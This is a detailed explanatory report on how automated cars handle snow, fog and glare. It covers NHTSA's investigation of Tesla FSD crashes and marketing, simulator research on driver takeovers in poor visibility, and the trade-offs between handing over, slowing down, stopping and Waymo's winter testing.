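Tesla's main technical answer to glare is a software change it calls "direct photon counting". NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first investigation, reports that Tesla told investors in April 2025 that this breakthrough eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. The name suggests that the neural network receives the camera sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. This could help in low sun, because ordinary processing can discard detail in very bright and very dark areas. It would help less in fog or snowfall, which scatter light before it reaches the lens, and not at all if slush covers the lens.

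NHTSA has asked for the test results, which hardware versions can use the feature, and whether Tesla thinks it would have helped in each crash. It has also asked whether Tesla changed the monitor's alarm thresholds as a result. Fewer alarms would be appropriate if the cameras cope better with glare, but if Tesla has overestimated the improvement, drivers would get their warnings later than before.

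In the letter, NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and wants the related test records and internal messages. The letter does not describe the document's contents, although the title sounds damaging.

Tesla's other defence is that the driver is responsible. It states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. An attentive driver can see fog or low sun, but not how well the cameras are working in those conditions. With a sun visor down, a person may make out a lorry ahead that the cameras can't detect because of the glare, and may assume that the car has detected it too. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible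 for stepping in.

NHTSA is therefore also examining what Tesla tells its customers. Its letter lists 15 examples of marketing and posts by Tesla and Musk. In one, Tesla responded to a video of a drive in poor visibility by writing that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about FSD's problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions". For each example, Tesla must say whether the claim is accurate, whether it implies more capability than the system has, and whether the company plans to correct it.

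The whiteout claim may be true in that FSD has driven through such conditions, but a successful drive doesn't show how often FSD would succeed or whether it would have detected a stopped car. A driver who believes the claim may also assume that if no alert appears in a snowstorm, the cameras are working well. The nine crashes give reason to doubt that assumption.

Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Forced To Rename 'Full-Self Driving' In Europe Due To Regulatory Pressure* (2026). It has kept the American name. In November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to early users. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), this version is meant to control speed better in bad weather. It also monitors drivers less strictly in the faster driving modes, which could weaken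 the main safeguard when an alert fails.

#### The missing answers

Tesla's 24 answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes. The answers on the handover intervals and the yellow alert were still due in August. By early December, no answers had become public, and NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation.

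Much of the material may stay secret. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier response, so no public version exists. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) concerns data on 22 crash reports. Outsiders therefore know Tesla's analysis of the crashes mainly from NHTSA's short summaries, which may leave out evidence both for and against Tesla.

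### Drivers' accounts of snow

The investigation has produced no public evidence about snow, but some of the 103 Tesla users whom Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed had driven in it. A Canadian driver said that Autopilot sometimes switched off abruptly, with warning beeps, when too much snow covered the cameras, which the driver found "a little jarring". Another driver lost Autopilot on a motorway one winter because slush had covered the radar at the front of the car. A third said that FSD sometimes would not start in rain or snow, and that the car gave bad weather as the reason.

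In these cases the car did detect a limit and tell the driver. A covered sensor is probably easier to recognise than haze or glare. The Canadian driver complained about how suddenly the system switched off. Snow usually takes minutes to build up on a camera, so the car should often be able to warn the driver earlier.

The case of the driver whose car had slush on its radar also illustrates an argument for Tesla's camera-only design. If a system needs both cameras and radar, slush on either can switch it off. A car without radar can keep driving itself in the same slush, which is an advantage if its cameras still have a good view. If they don't, the driver loses the useful warning that the system switching off would have given.

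Other drivers did not know why the car had issued a takeover warning. One described seeing a red steering wheel symbol and an instruction to take over immediately while driving on an empty motorway late at night.

The interviews show what can happen, but not how often. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited participants through online forums and social media, 91% were men, and nearly a third were engineers, so the participants probably knew more about the system than most owners. They also described older software, in some cases on cars that still used radar.

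Several drivers took over before the car reached its limit. One switched Autopilot off for the rest of a rainstorm if it gave a warning more than once or twice. Another felt much less safe using the automation than driving manually when bad weather hid the road, and preferred to take the wheel.

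## Whether handing over in snow is safer than the alternatives

Some Tesla drivers preferred to take the wheel when bad weather hid the road. The case for handing over in snow depends on this being safer than anything the car could do by itself.

An obvious objection to handing over in snow is that the car does the easy driving and leaves the hardest part to the driver, an irony that Bainbridge described. A person driving by hand would have seen the sky darken, felt the tyres slip on a bend and slowed down before the worst of the snow shower. The driver of an eyes-off car takes over on the same stretch of road without that preparation or much recent practice, and may see little further than the car's sensors could.

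Handing over may still be safer than letting the car continue, because a driver who is out of practice may do better than software that can no longer detect the lane. Which of them would drive more safely can differ even between two snow showers on the same road.

### How well people cope

Waymo (2019), the driverless taxi company, cites a US Department of Transportation estimate that weather contributes to 21% of American crashes each year. How much bad weather raises the risk depends on how much driving people do in it. If 7% of all driving were in bad weather, a kilometre in it would be about 3.5 times as dangerous as a kilometre in other conditions. If the share were 15%, it would be about 1.5 times as dangerous. The estimate also combines snow with rain and fog, and nearly all the drivers it covers were already driving before conditions became dangerous, so it is a poor guide to the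 risk for people who have just looked up from a screen.

An experiment in Newcastle comes closer. Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles*, put 76 people in a simulator, 37 of them aged 20 to 35 and 39 aged 60 to 81. Some drove on a city road at 30 mph and the others on a motorway at 60 mph. The car drove itself for a minute while the driver read aloud from a tablet. A stationary car then blocked the lane, and the system asked the driver to take over when that car was 20 seconds away. Each driver did this in clear weather, rain, heavy snow and thick fog, in random order.

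| Weather | Visibility | Average time from request to indicating | Average time to collision on leaving the lane | Average peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 m | 8.8 s | 9.4 s | 2.7 m/s² |
| Rain | 400 m | 10.8 s | 7.3 s | 2.8 m/s² |
| Snow | 200 m | 16.3 s | 4.5 s | 4.3 m/s² |
| Fog | 100 m | 18.8 s | 2.8 s | 4.0 m/s² |

Li and colleagues also counted collisions, including driving off the road, and near misses in which the driver cleared the lane with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. They recorded two such events in clear weather and rain combined, 23 in snow and 50 in fog. Older drivers had 17 of the 23 in snow.

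Yet snow hardly affected how soon drivers first steered or braked. Younger drivers took 3.76 seconds in snow and 3.09 in clear weather, while older drivers were slightly quicker in snow, at 4.16 seconds compared with 4.46 in clear weather. Across all drivers, the effect of weather on takeover time could have been due to chance, so a manufacturer that measured only takeover time would have concluded that snow made little difference.

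Visibility probably explains most of the harm, because a long warning helps much less if the driver can't see the obstacle for most of it. On the motorway, the stationary car was 536 m away when the request came, but in snow the drivers could see only 200 m. If they held their speed, the car came into view 12.5 seconds after the request. By then they had been at the controls for about eight seconds without seeing why, and they had 7.5 seconds left before reaching it.

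The simulator could not reproduce a slippery surface, so real snow would probably have been even harder. The average peak acceleration of 4.3 m/s² is well above the 2.5 m/s² possible on the slippery road in the earlier examples.

But the experiment only partly tests the premise. The simulated system detected the obstacle from the same distance in all weather, so people took over from a machine that perceived the road much better than they could. A real car would hand over because its own perception was failing. The experiment also had no group that drove manually throughout, which would have shown how much of the trouble came from the snow alone, and no group whose car slowed down or stopped by itself.

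### What a person can add

Defenders of the handover reply that people have ways of driving in snow that the software lacks. When snow covers the lane markings, a driver can follow wheel tracks, the tail lights ahead or a line of roadside trees. Someone who knows the road may remember that the next bridge freezes before the rest of the road. A driver can also decide that the trip isn't worth it and leave at the next exit.

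The evidence that handing over in snow is safer than the alternatives is mostly indirect. People drive every winter on roads with no visible paint, while even retrained lane detectors did badly in simulated snow. Human drivers may not keep this advantage. Waymo reports in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road surface and draws on the behaviour of other road users. Comparing a person and a machine on the same snowy road would provide stronger evidence, particularly if the person had been reading for half an hour beforehand, as a driver might before a handover.

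A good system also hands over before the worst conditions arrive, an approach that the Newcastle results give some support. Drivers did almost as well in rain with 400 m of visibility as in clear weather. There were two dangerous events in 152 drives across those two conditions, compared with 23 in 76 drives in snow. Handing over while the driver can still see 400 m therefore looks much safer than waiting until visibility has fallen to 200 m.

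The driver then has to continue into the thicker snow, a situation Li and colleagues did not test. By then, though, the driver would have been steering for a while and would know how the road felt. There would also still be time to turn off.

### Staying out of the snow

A self-driving car can avoid a handover in snow by not driving in snow. Waymo, which has no driver to hand over to, relies heavily on this option. On 23 November 2026 it stopped its San Francisco Bay Area service because of expected heavy rain and flooding, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). In snowy cities, the company expects pauses that "may last for hours or even days", as quoted in Alaska News' *Self-driving cars are coming to Alaska to practice in the snow* (2026).

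Forecasts sometimes miss dangerous weather. In Atlanta, an empty Waymo stopped in deep water before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta and, because of forecasts, in four Texas cities. A small snow shower can be just as hard to predict as the Atlanta storm, so a car that relies on forecasts still needs a plan for snow that nobody forecast.

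Refusing to switch on the automation in a private car doesn't necessarily prevent a trip through snow, because the owner may drive the whole way by hand. That is still safer than a sudden handover, because the driver has been paying attention from the start and knows about the snow before leaving. Sometimes the safest advice is to stay off the roads, whether a person or the automation would be driving. Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Georgia officials asked everyone to do this before an ice storm in January 2026.

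Re-routing disrupts a trip less than cancelling it. A detour of an extra 15 km at 100 km/h adds nine minutes, and the driver can keep watching a film. It works only if the other road is clear and the system is allowed to drive on it.

### Slowing down within a smaller domain

A car can also keep driving in a more limited way. Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, develops the approach mentioned earlier, in which a car shrinks its operational design domain during the drive to match what its systems can still do. Colwell implemented the approach as a proof of concept, and Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018) presented the safety concept in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*.

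Colwell writes about failures inside the car, but the idea also applies to snow. The car in the earlier example, with a detection range of 60 m on a slippery road, could keep driving itself at up to about 58 km/h if it could still locate the lane.

Lower speed also helps the driver if a handover follows. Li and colleagues gave every driver 20 seconds' warning, but in snow the drivers on the 30 mph city road had nine dangerous events and those on the 60 mph motorway had 14. The roads differed in more than speed, so the comparison is only suggestive. The slower drivers did see the obstacle earlier in snow, about 15 seconds ahead instead of 7.5.

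The drawback of a slow mode is that it needs a lot of testing. The manufacturer has to show that the system works at 58 km/h in snow, including wet snow that sticks to sensors. This is most of the work that BMW and Mercedes-Benz avoided by keeping their systems off in bad weather.

### The danger of a stationary car

Stopping is often the cautious choice on a quiet street, but on a snowy motorway other drivers may not see the stopped car in time to avoid it.

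Suppose the next driver is travelling at 100 km/h, can see 100 m through the snow, needs 1.5 seconds to react and can brake at 2.5 m/s². The outcome depends on how fast the car ahead is still moving.

| Speed of the car ahead | Distance the next driver needs | What happens with a view of 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 59 m | The driver slows down in time |
| 30 km/h | 105 m | A bump, with a speed difference of about 18 km/h |
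| Stationary | 196 m | A crash at about 79 km/h |

Each vehicle that approaches a car stopped in its lane might hit it. If one arrives every five seconds, 120 will arrive in ten minutes. If one driver in 1,000 notices the stopped car too late, the chance of a crash in that time is about 11%. A first crash leaves wreckage for later drivers to avoid, and people who get out of their cars may be standing among it.

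Hazard lights reduce the danger because they can be visible from further away than a snow-covered car. If the next driver sees them from 200 m, that driver has just enough room to stop. Stopping on the hard shoulder is much better than stopping in the lane, but a plough may have piled snow there. The car also has to cross to the shoulder while the road markings are hidden and slush may be covering the sensors that should detect traffic alongside.

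Stopped Waymos caused milder problems during San Francisco's floods in November 2026. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one that stopped in a flooded crossing, where other cars had to drive around it, and another that sat in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that a third blocked traffic on a flooded boulevard. Most people on these city streets could see the cars and go round them, but drivers coming out of a snow squall at motorway speed would have had much less chance of doing so.

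Stopping is still right if the car can no longer perceive its surroundings and nobody takes the wheel. But the best place to stop is usually a car park or rest area before the snow, and stopping there requires the same early warning as a good handover.

### Sharing the work

The car can hand over only part of the driving. In heavy snow, the camera may lose the lane markings while the radar still detects a lorry 150 m ahead. The driver could then steer by following the wheel tracks while the car kept its distance from the lorry and capped the speed.

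As a simpler alternative, Li and colleagues suggest projecting the road environment onto a head-up display for drivers who take over in bad weather. Their results support this, because the simulated car had located the obstacle but the drivers then couldn't see it for many seconds. A marker on the windscreen could have shown them where it was. In real snow, the marker might be wrong or missing, and a driver who trusted it too much could assume the road was empty because no marker appeared.

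Shared control also makes it harder to know who is doing what. If the driver steers towards a gap while the car brakes for a false radar echo, the result may be worse than if either had sole control. Sharing control is most promising when the tasks are easy to separate, such as when the driver steers and the car limits speed.

A remote assistant is alert, unlike a driver who has been watching a film, but sees the snow only through the car's own cameras. Remote help suits decisions that can wait a minute, such as which car park to use. *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) gives a small example in which nobody has to steer the car by video. A passenger who arrives at a snowbank can press a button to move the car forward, or ask Waymo's support staff to find a clearer spot.

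A storm also affects many cars at once. If 100 cars in one city each needed five minutes of help within the same ten minutes, the operator would need 50 assistants.

### Better winter sensing and Waymo's cars

The most ambitious alternative is a car that can drive itself through snow, which Waymo is trying to build. Its cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, with heaters and small wipers to keep the sensors clear. They measure the traction under each wheel and will use snow tyres, according to Alaska News. When traction falls, the software adjusts speed, acceleration and braking. By October 2025 Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and was practising slides on ice at closed tracks.

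Cold weather can impair a car's perception even when its sensors are clean. Alaska News cites a 2022 study in which car exhaust condensing in cold air produced ghost objects in lidar data. It also quotes Frances Zhu, a researcher at the Colorado School of Mines, who calls black ice "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". Measuring traction under the wheels reveals ice only once the car is on it.

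Waymo got less practice in snow in Denver than it had hoped. Metzger reported in Westword that the company's first winter there was the city's hottest and driest in nearly a century. Waymo told Denver7 that snow and freezing rain in other cities would prepare the whole fleet, since what one car learns benefits the others (Fish, 2026, *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*). That is plausible for recognising slush but less so for local habits, such as which streets the city ploughs first, and Waymo has said it is still learning how each city responds to snow.

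Public rides in Denver began on 1 September 2026, and by early December more than 100 driverless taxis were on its streets, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026). Driverless testing has also started in Detroit, where employees will get the first rides, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026). But Waymo was still testing in snow in late November, with trained drivers at the wheel in snowy cities. This winter it is also collecting data on heavy snowfall and running closed-course trials in Alaska.

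Those trained drivers are a kind of human fallback, but a much better one than an eyes-off car has, because they watch the road throughout and their job is to intervene.

Driverless cars have little safety record in snow so far. Waymo's cars have covered more than 300 million driverless miles, but its published safety data, which runs to June 2026, includes no driving in snow. Steven Waslander, a robotics professor at the University of Toronto who studies winter driving, said in February that no commercial automated service was operating in winter conditions. He also said that many of those conditions were "reasonably manageable".

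Driverless cars will take longer to handle snow on motorways. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several entered construction zones, and the company suspended commercial freeway rides everywhere (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban was unrelated to weather, but it means Waymo's taxi service is not currently gaining experience of snow at motorway speeds.

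### Whether to skip the eyes-off stage

Ford, General Motors and Honda still plan to rely on a driver as the fallback. Doug Field, who leads Ford's work on electric vehicles and software, argues that an eyes-off system can start saving people time immediately and affordably, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, which reported a Reuters analysis. General Motors intends its system to cover 600,000 miles of mapped highways. This approach is attractive because most journeys involve no snow, and on the few that do, a licensed adult is already behind the wheel. If the car warns the driver well in advance, they can finish a trip that a driverless car might have to abandon.

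John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo who sits on the board of the carmaker Rivian, thinks that neither the carmakers that tried eyes-off systems nor their customers found them worth the trouble. Paul Thomas, who runs the North American business of the supplier Bosch, doubts whether they will ever make economic sense. Ta Nea also reports a McKinsey estimate that developing an eyes-off system can cost up to $1.5 billion, nearly twice as much as a supervised one. These objections are about value for money, and they could all be right even if every handover were safe.

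Bryant Walker Smith objects that an eyes-off car that reaches its limits has to keep driving while the driver gets ready, and he suggests that it may make more sense for the industry to go straight to driverless systems. If the car must be able to drive on into a snow shower and then stop safely when nobody responds, its engineers will already have done much of the work of building a car that needs no driver.

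But driverless cars would have to stop far more often than eyes-off cars, which can first ask a driver to take over. Suppose that 100,000 cars each meet 30 snow showers in a winter that they can't drive through. If they were driverless and stopped every time, they would make three million stops. If they were eyes-off cars whose drivers failed to respond to one request in 100, they would make 30,000. Stopping in the lane may be tolerable only as a rare last resort.

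A driverless car with a steering wheel could avoid much of this dispute, because the occupant could choose between driving on and letting the car park itself. This is probably the best arrangement for private owners, but it requires a car that can reliably reach a safe place in snow and an occupant who is fit to drive.

### One shower, three responses

Suppose an eyes-off car is travelling at 100 km/h on a dry motorway when a road operator reports a snow shower that starts 1 km ahead and covers 3 km of road. Inside the shower, the car can reliably detect objects at 60 m, a person can see 120 m, and the road allows braking at 2.5 m/s². The car takes half a second to start braking, and a person takes 1.5 seconds.

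If the car hands over at once, the driver has 36 seconds before the snow, and taking the wheel within 10 seconds leaves at least 26 to settle in. With a 120 m view, the driver could stop for an obstacle from about 76 km/h, and at that speed would cross the shower in about two minutes and 20 seconds. A driver who continued at 100 km/h would hit a stationary car at about 70 km/h, so the handover is safe only if the driver also slows down.

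If the car keeps driving, it has to slow to 58 km/h. The crossing then takes about three minutes and five seconds, roughly 45 seconds longer, and the traffic behind has enough room to slow down.

If there is a rest area in the next kilometre, the car could wait there. A snow shower moving at 30 km/h would pass about six minutes after reaching it. Without a rest area, stopping in the lane is the worst of the three responses. Even if the car stopped on dry road, a shower heading towards it would arrive in two minutes.

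With these numbers, slowing down is the best choice because it adds less than a minute and does not depend on the driver. Small changes in the facts can make another option better.

| What changes | Better response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The car has no tested mode for snow | Early handover | Nobody knows whether its 60 m range is real |
| Slush cuts the car's range to 20 m | Early handover | The car could safely do only 32 km/h, with fast traffic behind it |
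| The car loses track of the lane | Handover, or a stop if nobody responds | Driving slowly doesn't help a car that may leave the road |
| The driver is asleep | Slow down, or wait at the rest area | A handover would probably fail |
| The snow first appears 150 m ahead | Slow down first | The car reaches it in 5.4 seconds, before many drivers could take over |
| A person can see only 50 m | Slow down | The person could safely do only 45 km/h |

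A person reacts more slowly than the car, so in this example the driver needs to see at least 76 m ahead to match a car that detects objects at 60 m. An engineer choosing between a handover and a slow mode would need to measure how far the driver can see and how far the car can detect objects in the same snow.

The car can also combine the responses. With only 150 m of warning, braking gently at 2 m/s² would slow it from 100 to 58 km/h in about 128 m, just before it reached the snow. It could request a takeover as it began to brake, so that the driver would take over a slower car. If the car has no tested mode for snow, the seconds between entering the shower and the driver's response would still be risky, but a crash at 58 km/h would involve about a third of the energy of one at 100 km/h.
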